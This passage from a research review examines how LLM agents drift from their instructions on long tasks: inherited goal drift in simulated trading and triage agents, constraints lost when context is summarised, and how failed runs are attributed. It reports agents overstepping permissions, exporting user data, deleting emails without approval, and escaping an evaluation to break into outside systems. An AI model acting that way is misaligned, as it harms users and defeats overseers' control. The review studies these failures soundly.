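The drift could also arise because a large old portfolio is harder to manage. To test this, the researchers kept the portfolio and the system prompt but emptied the rest of the context. Drift then no longer increased with the length of the first phase. This setup comes very close to the fresh-copy condition in the definition of goal drift. With the same holdings and instruction but no history, the agent served the system goal. This is the study's best evidence that the history causes the change.

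Arike and colleagues think the models imitate patterns in that history. An agent that has bought oil stocks for 32 quarters has 32 examples of doing so in its context, and another purchase is a likely continuation. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the agent repeats wrong purchases instead of arithmetic mistakes. To test the idea, the researchers replaced everything the agent had said and done in the first phase with a nonsense sentence and left the incoming messages unchanged. Drift scores rose with the amount of nonsense in the context.

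That result is weaker than it looks, because an agent that copies the nonsense makes no trades and so gets the highest possible drift score without pursuing a rival goal. The test shows that models copy their own past output, but not that they pick up an objective from it. Arike and colleagues also compared each model's scores in this test with its original drift scores across five lengths of the first phase. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and only one of the six they could calculate did. They call the evidence "only suggestive". Two scores that both rise with the length of the first phase will also tend to correlate anyway.

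The remaining hypothesis was that some models resist drift because they keep restating the system goal. Arike and colleagues tested this by having the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, each continue from the other's first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought wrong stocks for the first time. However, most of the individual differences were not significant, and a wide gap between the models remained whichever history they had.

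### Inherited drift

The swap raised the question of whether a sound agent can catch drift from another agent's record. Menon and colleagues made this the center of their study, which they ran between December 2025 and February 2026 with newer models. They used the same fund, ten seeds and a different score. Theirs looks at the state of the portfolio in each quarter:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}},$$

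where $B_{\text{system}}$ and $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ are the amounts in stocks that fit and oppose the system goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the total budget. When all the money is invested, the score equals the share in the wrong stocks. Unlike the earlier score, it can return to zero if the agent puts things right.

With profit as the system goal and 30 quarters of pressure, every model except the old GPT-4o mini showed little or no drift. Menon and colleagues then took a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted toward clean stocks, placed it in the other models' contexts as if it were their own history, and let them continue for ten quarters under the same system prompt. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had just resisted the same pressure, mostly continued GPT-4o mini's drifted behavior. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually named the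 right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to pursuing profit.

They also repeated the switching experiment with low emissions as the temporary goal and profit as the real one. GPT-4o mini completed the temporary phase and ten more quarters before another model took over.

| Model | Recovers from a run that drifted under pressure | Recovers after a 16-quarter temporary phase | Recovers after a 32-quarter temporary phase | Follows a reversed system prompt |
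|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

"Yes" in the three recovery columns means the model consistently returned to the system goal within ten quarters, so a model marked "No" may have recovered partly or in some runs. Each kind of takeover used a recorded run by GPT-4o mini, and Menon and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same model. The table suggests that inherited drift is common and that GPT-5.1 escaped it in every test with this fund, but it is a poor basis for ranking the models.

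The last column comes from a goal-reversal test. Each model spent 15 quarters maximizing profit as instructed, then continued from its own record after the researchers rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions, without announcing the change in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept buying for profit. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually detected the conflict. In one run it wrote that it had been doing the opposite of its mandate, and sold everything. Mixed behavior was very rare.

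The models that failed this test had not drifted in the strict sense, because they never left the goal they started with. But their failure shows how heavily a record of past actions can weigh against a current instruction. A model that inherits a drifted run has not strictly drifted either, since any early period of following the system goal belonged to a different model. Inherited drift does meet the causal part of the definition, because the same model serves the system goal when given a clean history.

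Menon and colleagues tested two other explanations. The ambiguous wording about existing holdings, which strongly affected GPT-5-mini, explains little of the inherited drift in most other models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse with the clearer prompt. To test whether models drift because they give the system prompt too little weight, the researchers added a user message that demanded the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system prompt. Qwen3-235B came next, although it had been among the worst at resisting inherited drift. The Gemini models nearly always obeyed the user. How often a model followed the system prompt in a direct conflict was therefore a poor predictor of its drift.

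### The emergency room

To test whether the results held outside finance, Menon and colleagues had the agent manage the queue in a hospital emergency room. They instructed it to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, regardless of how ill the patients were. Each hour, new patients arrived, critical patients had a 20% chance of dying, and the agent received complaints, legal warnings and news of deaths. The drift score was the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the maximum possible number of such pairs.

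Most models kept to the instruction through 45 hours of this, though less steadily than in the fund. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Inherited drift was much weaker. When models took over a queue that GPT-4o mini had managed under pressure, only Qwen3-235B failed to recover. After a temporary goal, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover.

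Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than trading, and that differences in the length of the simulations or the models' own values may also have played a part. The models' values complicate this test because an agent scores badly if it starts treating the sickest patients first, and a model might do that because of its training in ethics rather than the length of the run. These experiments used only five seeds.

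### Stocks that nobody sold

The hardest result to classify is the partial competence described earlier, in which agents bought stocks that served the right goal but kept their old ones. This was the usual pattern among models that took over from GPT-4o mini after a 32-quarter temporary phase. Menon and colleagues classify it as drift, partly because the same models had recovered fully in other settings.

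On this score, the pattern looks much like a full change of goal. Suppose a fund has forty quarters' worth of money in the wrong stocks, and an agent then buys the right ones for ten quarters without selling anything. Ignoring price changes, 40/50 of the portfolio is still in the wrong stocks, so the score is 0.8. An agent that had fully adopted the wrong goal and kept buying the wrong stocks would score 1.

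A transcript from Qwen3-235B supports a competing explanation, that the agent keeps the right goal but fails to act on it. Three quarters after its goal was switched to profit, the model correctly stated that profit was now its only objective. It called two of its clean-energy holdings a drag on returns and "prime candidates for sale", but then wrote that it had "no explicit sell orders" and kept them. A model still attached to low emissions would be unlikely to describe its clean stocks this way. Qwen3-235B seems to have misunderstood what it was allowed to do, since its prompt already told it to sell whatever was no longer the best investment.

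The earlier study by Arike and colleagues has similar evidence. When asked to state its goal at the end of one run, GPT-4o restated the aim of low emissions, reviewed its portfolio and recommended selling two heavy emitters at once. The question contained no new information, but it was enough to make the model identify the omission. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) names this kind of failure.

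That paper calls it "binding drift" when the model loses the connection between the goal and the thing it applies to, even though both are in the context.

These models' ability to sell doesn't show that a later agent keeps buying because it inherited a goal. A record of many quarters in which an earlier agent mostly bought may instead have taught it a habit of buying and not selling. The test with the emptied context can't distinguish these explanations either, because clearing the history would remove an inherited habit as well as an inherited goal.

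A better test would add some stocks to the old portfolio that are bad for both goals, from companies that pollute heavily and barely grow. An agent still pursuing low emissions would sell these and keep the clean ones, while an agent that had merely stopped selling would keep everything. The test could also include a neutral reminder that the agent may sell without further permission. If the agent then sold the clean stocks, it had probably kept its goal all along. If it gave new reasons for keeping them, the case for drift would be much stronger. Neither study ran these tests, so for now the high scores from unsold stocks are poor evidence that an agent's goal has changed.

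### Coding agents under pressure

Both studies gave the agent a goal in a prompt, offered it two opposite choices and put it under far more persistent pressure than it would face in most workplaces. The models tested are now several generations old. Arike and colleagues advised against using their simulation to compare future models because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had a nearly perfect result.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) measured goal drift in software work in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Their agent received twelve requests to add features to a small codebase, along with a standing instruction that favored one value over another. One instruction told it to save time by relying on a stored login check instead of repeating the check before sensitive operations. The code contained comments with arguments for the competing value. They ran each condition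 ten times and used a program to search the agent's code for violations.

GPT-5 mini followed the time-saving instruction at first, but by the ninth request it broke the instruction in every run. The order of the requests was random, so the later ones were no harder on average. This is one of the clearest increases over time in any drift experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the same instruction. The models generally gave way more easily to comments that appealed to security or privacy than to comments against them. Grok was an exception, as it exported raw user records despite a privacy instruction and told the user so.

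As the number of steps grew in these runs, the agent also saw more arguments against its instruction and had more of its own violations in its context. Some of the comments were close to orders, such as a notice that banned the export of raw personal data with immediate effect and threatened to report violations to a vice president. An agent that obeyed it may have believed that the company had changed its policy. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no agreed criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence.

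Violations can also increase without any change of goal. Even with no hostile comments in the code, GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly broke an instruction to write test passwords directly into the source. A language model checked these transcripts for deliberate violations and found none, and Saebo and colleagues think these may have been failures of ability. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that the odds of a coding agent following a target instruction fell by about 5.6% with each function it wrote, though the decline was uneven and the researchers had not planned to look for it. Some runs that broke the instruction early went back to following it intermittently, in 55% of the later cases, which looks more like forgetfulness than a new goal.

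### Long tasks without an adversary

Drift-like behavior can appear without outside pressure. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta had two models keep a pair of quantities near their targets over many turns. After each turn, the models saw their reward, which fell if they overshot. They often did well at first, but long before the context was full they began to push one quantity ever higher, and they usually did not recover. One model consumed more on each turn than on the last.

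The model may have switched from balancing to maximizing, or it may merely be continuing a rising series of numbers, which would produce the same actions. Pihlakas and colleagues list such self-imitation among their hypotheses. They could test it by restarting the model from the same quantities with an empty history, as Arike and colleagues did with the portfolio.

Other work uses the word "drift" for something that happens early. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models office tasks that they could complete within their permissions, but with tempting shortcuts that exceeded them. One agent, asked to draft a follow-up email, searched a manager's mailbox for background. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting too much data early on. Such an agent overreaches from the start while still working on the user's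 request, so it has no long period of compliance to drift from. An agent can also avoid violations by getting very little done. The model with the lowest violation rate, 3%, completed only 27% of its tasks.

The most recent test of agents on long, ordinary tasks found almost no drift. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build browser games from an empty folder, which took hours and typically around a thousand model calls. They divided each run into quarters, sampled operations from each, and had a language model judge whether every sampled operation still served the task. The judge found that 96% to 100% of the operations did for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. On the largest projects, Kimi K3 scored lowest in the first quarter, at 84.5%, and reached 96.2% in the last. Most of its lapses were breaches of procedure, such as starting to code when asked only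 for a plan.

GPT-6.1 Sol did depart from its original plan toward the end of large projects, though 91.4% of its operations at that stage still followed the plan. Nearly all the departures contributed to the game, and many happened because someone had approved a new feature after the plan was written. A score that compared late actions with the original plan would have counted these departures as drift.

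This is much closer to real use than a simulated fund, and the models are far newer. But building a game doesn't give the agents a strong competing goal, and a sample of operations can easily miss a single command that deletes a folder. The harness also compacted the context several times in each run, and the agents still kept track of what they were building. A project's purpose is probably easier to preserve in a summary than a one-line instruction to wait for approval, because almost everything in the project folder reflects that purpose.

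## Instructions lost when an agent's context is summarised

Compaction lets an agent keep working after it has filled its context window, the number of tokens the model can take in at once. It can also remove an instruction that the user still expects the agent to follow.

### How a summary replaces the history

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how this works in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents.

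1. After each of the model's turns, the harness compares the size of the context with a limit. Harnesses usually set this limit at 90% to 95% of the window.
2. When the context reaches the limit, the harness asks the model to summarize its work so far.
3. The harness starts a new context that contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The model works from this new context until it fills up too, and then summarizes it, old summary included.

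*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that once an agent's context is summarised, whatever the summary left out is unavailable to the model for the rest of the session. Summaries can leave out nearly everything. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had language models summarise histories of 100,000 tokens, the summaries averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens. A rule in the system prompt is fairly safe because the harness carries that prompt over unchanged, but a rule in a user's message is kept only if the model writes it into the summary.

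OpenCode's prompt does ask for such rules. It requests "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist", along with the work done, the work in progress and the next steps. Salle and colleagues suspect that rules are dropped anyway because models write down what they need to continue. An agent has to know the next step to continue, but it can keep working incorrectly without the rule.

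The agent's files make the imbalance worse. If a summary omits a feature that the user asked for, the half-written code and its documentation still show what the agent was building. But following an instruction to leave the database alone creates no such record, so even after 300 steps there is only an unchanged database and no file explaining why.

### Why this is neither drift nor compounding error

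Suppose a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for approval, but the summary describes the task as deleting promotional mail. If the agent then deletes emails without approval, this doesn't meet the definition of drift, because the system goal is no longer in the context, though it would look like drift to an observer.

This is not compounding error either. An expert who had only the summary would also start deleting, so every step after compaction may be correct by the standard of imitation learning. The only mistake was in the summary, and it can harm the user at every later step, like the first mistake in the proof of the squared bound. But the later losses in that proof occur because the policy performs badly in unfamiliar situations, while here even a perfect policy would cause them if it had only the summary.

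Errors can still build up across summaries. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a rule missing from one summary won't come back unless the user restates it or the agent reads it in a file.

### Rules that vanish while the scores hold steady

Salle and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on a few tasks from each of three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper from scratch. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model by training it further.

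The experiments varied the limit that triggers compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at the low end, and no more than about twice at the high end. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every limit. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench with the higher limits and 0.38 with the lowest. The PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion, and Gemini rarely filled its context.

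Compaction does little harm to the scores of models with long contexts, but the summaries often omit instructions. ProgramBench sets three rules in the first user message: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. A language model checked every summary for these rules, and its verdicts agreed well with those of a researcher who labeled 110 of the summaries. On average, the first summary of a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

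Some of this increase is probably due to which runs reach the later compactions. With the lowest limit, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run and its summaries lacked 0.51 rules on average, while GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times and its summaries lacked 2.73. The later averages therefore come mostly from models that drop more rules to begin with.

ProgramBench gives all its instructions at the start, whereas real users add them as they go. Salle and colleagues therefore also took 44 real coding sessions from a public collection, had a language model list the 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries kept 81% of them. They dropped 6.2% of the requirements about features, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits on what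 to touch. A second judge, from another developer, put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19% and found the same contrast.

### Constraints at the start of a long history

Wang and colleagues study side constraints, their term for user instructions that govern how a task is carried out and continue to apply in later turns. Removing a side constraint leaves the task the same but changes which ways of doing it are acceptable. In one of their examples, a user asks the assistant to tell Sarah that the user will be late (the task) and to show a draft before sending anything from now on (the side constraint).

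They wrote 15 such constraints and inserted them, one at a time, at the start of long histories of chat, tool use and web research. After compaction, a language model judged whether the constraint was still there, and on average 17% were.

That average covers eight setups with very different results. Two of them don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes tokens that a small model rates as dispensable. Both lost practically every constraint. Without these two setups, the average is about 23%. With the prompt that OpenClaw uses, which reserves a section for constraints, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of them in research histories but only 6.7% in long chats.

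The gap between 17% here and 81% in the real coding sessions is large, but the two tests differed greatly, in ways that affect retention. Most of the models Wang and colleagues used were small, the constraint came at the very beginning, and it often had nothing to do with the conversation that followed. In histories of only 10,000 tokens from tool-using agents, retention reached about 90%. Constraints generally survived more often when they came later, and calling them important helped somewhat. However, no setup kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, even though those constraints concerned the task at hand.

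### Keeping the constraints in a separate list

Wang and colleagues propose keeping side constraints in a separate list instead of relying on the summary to preserve them. Each time the user sends a message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks it for instructions that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. The model adds each one to the list as a single sentence, unless it is already there. At compaction, the harness attaches the list to the end of the summary.

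The lists contained between 90.3% and 95.1% of the constraints, depending on the type of history. To see whether this changed behavior, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b a request and two possible responses, only one of which obeyed the constraint. With the summary alone, it chose the right response about 54% of the time, little better than chance. With the list attached, it did so 93.4% to 96.3% of the time. Telling the summarizing model to preserve every constraint was much less effective. In the long chats, this instruction raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another, compared with 90.3% for the separate list.

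These figures are for constraints that the researchers phrased as single plain sentences. Users also state constraints indirectly or spread them over several messages, which probably makes them harder to extract.

### Rules that stay in the context

A model can also neglect a rule that is still in its context. In the same experiments by Wang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b chose the obedient response 65% of the time when the constraint came at the start of the 100,000 tokens of uncompacted tool use. It did so 46% of the time with no constraint stated, and 98% when the constraint came right after a summary. For two smaller models, a constraint at the start of the full history made almost no difference.

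Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, studied how agents come to neglect instructions as a conversation gets longer. An agent investigated a server fault and, in the second turn, read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report that tested all eight rules. Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it gave the incident number every time.

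The data only partly support Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. The decline was mostly in one rule, the ban on bullet points. Even at turn 25, Mistral Large 3 almost always obeyed the bans on the first person and on the word "however". Qwen 3.5 also used bullet points increasingly often, but it often failed to meet a requirement too, ending its response with a prescribed marker in less than half of the runs at every length. Gemma 4 broke no rules in this version of the test.

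Part of the pattern may arise because the model copies its own earlier responses. Each response with an incident number or a stray bullet point gives it another example to copy, while a response that obeys the ban on bullet points gives it none. This effect resembles self-conditioning, and Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate it from the effect of the growing distance to the policy file.

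Models can also depart from instructions that they can still restate. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had seven models revise research proposals over six turns while a user kept asking for more novelty or another component. The brief and its hard constraints stayed in the context, and the models could restate the constraints almost perfectly in a side copy of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, still found that the final proposal departed from at least one constraint in 7.9% of runs for GPT-5.4 and 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. About nine in ten of these departures stretched a constraint rather than breaking it, though GPT-5.4 judged every model much more harshly. The user's pressure seems to have mattered more than the number of turns, since the models stayed closer to the brief when the user only wrote "Continue".

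Without such pressure, the decline can be modest. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, accuracy in following constraints fell by up to 12% in three of the setups, but by 27% when the user added or replaced constraints at arbitrary points.

Neglecting an instruction could be part of goal drift, because the instruction is still in the agent's context. But using a bullet point in a report against instructions doesn't serve a competing goal, so most of what these studies measured looks more like a lapse than goal drift.

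### From a lost rule to a broken one

A missing rule does no harm until the agent has a reason to break it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes a test that supplies such a reason in every run. An agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and works on harmless tasks. The harness then compacts the history, and the user asks for something the rule forbids. Across seven models and nine rules, no agent broke a rule that was still in its full context. After compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs. Agents that had never received the rule broke it in 47% of runs, so more than half of the runs had no violation even when the rule was completely absent.

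The clearest evidence that omitting a rule from the summary causes an agent to break it comes from one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs after reading its own summaries and in 53% after reading summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though each case had only 15 runs.

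Compaction raised violations of arbitrary company policies from none to 50%, but raised violations of prohibitions that training also instills, such as not revealing secret keys, by only 6 percentage points. An instruction to wait for approval before deleting old newsletters is closer to a company policy. In a separate test of company policies with three models, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message and did not raise it when the rule was in the system prompt.

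Chen's summaries were deliberately short, so the loss may be smaller in ordinary use. When the limit was cut from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and the rate at which agents broke the rules rose from 7% to 28%.

Wang and colleagues used a weaker temptation in an experiment modeled on the loss of Yue's emails. They told gpt-oss-120b to go through 460 emails, suggest deletions and not act until told to. None of the 20 runs deleted anything before compaction. Of the 20 summaries, 5 kept the instruction to wait. The researchers continued from each summary five times, with messages such as "Keep going." that did not approve any deletions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations that had lost the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 that still had it.

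When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. In one of these, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. Restoring the lost rule therefore prevented more than half of the unauthorized deletions, and the rest happened because the agent neglected the rule even when it was restored. No run continued past this point with its full history, so nobody knows how many emails the agent would have deleted without compaction.

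In ordinary work, the link is much harder to detect. Salle and colleagues took the ProgramBench runs that had no violations before the first compaction and checked each rule after each summary. The agent broke the rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%), and in 3 of 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%). Both differences are in the expected direction, but both could easily be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 ProgramBench runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it had already broken one before any compaction.

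The studies are compatible because they measured different things. Chen asked the agent for the forbidden action right after compaction, whereas in the coding sessions half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. How often a lost constraint leads to a violation depends on what the agent encounters next and what it would do without the rule.

### Permissions that nobody gave

Summaries can also add instructions. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared summaries written by two small open models with a record of what the agent was allowed to do. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries contained an invented restriction, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained an invented permission. In one case, a colleague approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval, but the model summarised this as a conditional approval.

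Summaries rarely say that a user gave permission when they didn't, but the error is dangerous. An agent continuing from summaries that contained such a false permission took an unauthorized action in 24 of 120 runs. It did so in 7 when neutral filler replaced the false sentences, and in none when it had the full history. Chu chose this comparison after seeing the data, and a later set of runs showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. If Yue's agent had a summary like this, it would have started deleting believing that she had already agreed.

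## Where failures begin in recorded agent runs

The researchers who tested compaction knew which rule a summary had lost because they had put the rule into the conversation themselves. Someone investigating an ordinary failed run has only the trajectory and has to work backwards from the failure to find where it began. A small mistake that the agent never caught would suggest compounding error. If the agent had instead switched to a different objective and pursued it competently, that would suggest goal drift.

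### The decisive error

People investigating a failed run usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the run succeed. Suppose an agent is compiling a company's sales figures. At step 5 it mistypes a command and fixes it at once. At step 12 it opens last year's file instead of this year's. At step 40 it overwrites the company's summary with the wrong totals, and at step 60 it reports that it has finished. The damage happens at step 40, but the decisive error is at step 12, because with the right file the agent would have written the right totals. The typing mistake at step 5 isn't decisive because it didn't affect the result.

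This is a claim about a run that never took place. An investigator could test it by restarting the agent at step 12, several times with the right file and several times with the wrong one. A single success with the right file would prove little, since the agent chooses partly at random and might simply do better the second time. If the agent finishes correctly in 80% of the restarts with the right file and 10% of those with the wrong file, step 12 mattered. For the typing mistake, the two figures would be about the same. In the studies below, people or language models estimate the answer by reading the recorded runs instead of restarting the agent.

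They also look for slightly different things. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, define the root cause as the first divergence from a correct execution, though their annotators mark the first error that had consequences. They then assign the fault to the model, the harness, the environment or the grader. The grader is included because a faulty one can fail a run in which the agent did everything right. The labels in two older sets of runs mark the decisive step (Who&When) and the critical step (AgentRx). In the sales example, all these definitions pick step 12. They give different answers when a run contains two independent mistakes that would each have ruined it, because correcting only the first would not have saved the run.

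### Why judges do worse on longer runs

People can't read every log, so researchers increasingly use a language model to judge them. The record of a long run can reach millions of tokens, and the evidence may be far from the visible failure. Raj and colleagues cite the agents that escaped an OpenAI evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each pass they found evidence they had missed before.

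To measure the difficulty, the researchers collected 50 failed runs with a median record of 286,000 tokens and had people label the root cause of each. They scored model judges by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong attributions and missed ones. After a single pass, GPT-5.5 scored 0.36 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.47. The researchers then gave the judges three more turns. Opus reached 0.61 when told to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet examined, but reached only 0.48 when simply asked to reconsider. GPT-5.5 reached 0.57 with either instruction, so the instruction to look for new evidence had an advantage only for Opus.

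Judges may fail on long records because they settle early on a plausible explanation and leave the rest of the record unread. On short records there is little left to read, and the extra turns often led judges to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Results on Who&When, a set of failed runs by teams of agents, support the same conclusion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* that the model Qwen3.5-plus correctly identified the step where the failure began in 38.1% of the 126 shorter runs and 17.2% of the 58 longer ones. It identified the responsible agent about equally often in both, at 54.0% and 53.4%. The longer runs were also more complex, which could account for part of the gap in finding the step. But when the researchers used a separate program to select the most unusual fifth of the steps and showed the model only those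 and their neighbors, its accuracy at finding the step in longer runs rose to 25.9%. This suggests that irrelevant text had made the step harder to find.

A judge that marks the first visible failure as the start of the error will tend to date the error too late, which would make failures in long runs seem to begin later than they do. The labels are therefore least reliable for long runs, which are the most relevant to this report.

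Researchers have also labeled few runs that are long by current standards. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) assembled 2,518 runs, partly because earlier work had concentrated on short tasks. Its runs average 28 steps for software repair, 33 for terminal work and 10 for biological data analysis. The longest have 200 steps. The game-building agents described earlier typically made around a thousand model calls.

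### HORIZON's seven categories

HORIZON, a benchmark from April 2026, is one of the largest collections of labeled failures. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, of which 1,995 failed. The tasks involve websites, an operating system's command line, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms.

The researchers measured a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it, so that an easy task wouldn't count as long just because an agent repeated a failed click. They then lengthened command-line and website tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time. They added steps to the command-line tasks, such as checking a file's permissions before changing them, and joined separate website tasks into one request. Such a request might ask for customers' opinions of a brush, the total of a canceled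 order and the total of a pending one.

With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% at the three longer settings. If the second setting had chained two of the short tasks, independent errors would have left the rate at about 86%. The longer tasks must have been harder to plan. Early mistakes could not have compounded by leading the model into strange situations where it then chose badly, because it wrote its whole plan before the arms moved and never saw the result of an action.

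The judge sorted failures into seven categories. Four describe the course of the run:

- environment errors, when the agent misses or mishandles a change in its surroundings
- instruction errors, when the request is unclear or the agent grasps only part of it
- planning errors, which cover both bad plans and badly chosen actions
- history error accumulation, when the agent builds on an earlier mistake

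The other three concern the agent's information and assumptions. A memory limitation means information has dropped out of the agent's context. Catastrophic forgetting, at least in the paper's examples, means the agent neglects information that is still in its context. A false assumption is something the agent treats as true without ever checking it.

| Domain | Failed runs | Planning | Instruction | Environment | Memory limitation |
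|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 1,282 | 36.7% | 25.9% | 17.3% | 15.1% |
| Websites | 582 | 74.9% | not given | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| Robot arms | 78 | 94.9% | not given | not given | not given |
| Databases | 53 | 79.3% | not given | not given | 0% |

History error accumulation, the category closest to compounding error, accounts for 0.1% of the command-line failures and none of the others. That would be about one run in the collection.

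GPT-5-mini and Claude failed in different ways, though planning errors were the most common type for both, at 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Memory limitations made up 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's, while environment errors made up 32.5% of Claude's.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but they don't break failures down by task length, only by domain and model. The totals aren't quite consistent either. They attribute 27.5% of all failures to memory limitations, forgetting and false assumptions combined, yet they report 20.8% for one model and 6.6% for the other. The overall share should fall between those two figures.

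### How far annotators agree

Two experts labeled the same 40 failed runs, and the researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of runs on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. The experts' kappa was 0.61. The model judge and one human annotator, also on 40 runs, reached 0.84. If chance agreement is 40%, these values correspond to matching labels on about 77% and 90% of the runs.

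The judge agrees with a person more than another expert does, which is odd, possibly because the researchers had calibrated it and it may have learned one annotator's way of drawing the boundaries between categories. In that case, the 0.84 shows that the judge applies those boundaries consistently, but another expert would still dispute a fair number of the labels. A sample of 40 also provides almost no information about rare categories. History error accumulation accounts for only about one failure in a thousand, so the annotators probably never saw a case of it.

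### What a label leaves open

In one of HORIZON's published examples, an agent has to count how often the word "error" appears in each of seven log files. It finds eight lines in its output instead of seven and investigates. At step 4, it counts the files in the system directory /etc, which is unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues classify this failure as history error accumulation, but they also describe the agent's reasoning as having gradually drifted from the original objective, so a reader could cite the same four steps as evidence of either compounding error or goal drift.

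Neither is very convincing. Two other published command-line examples also end with an agent abandoning its task to count files in /etc, one at step 3 and one at step 11. Agents working on three different tasks are unlikely to all switch to counting those files by chance. A common source, such as a worked example in the prompt, seems more likely, and the label would not show it.

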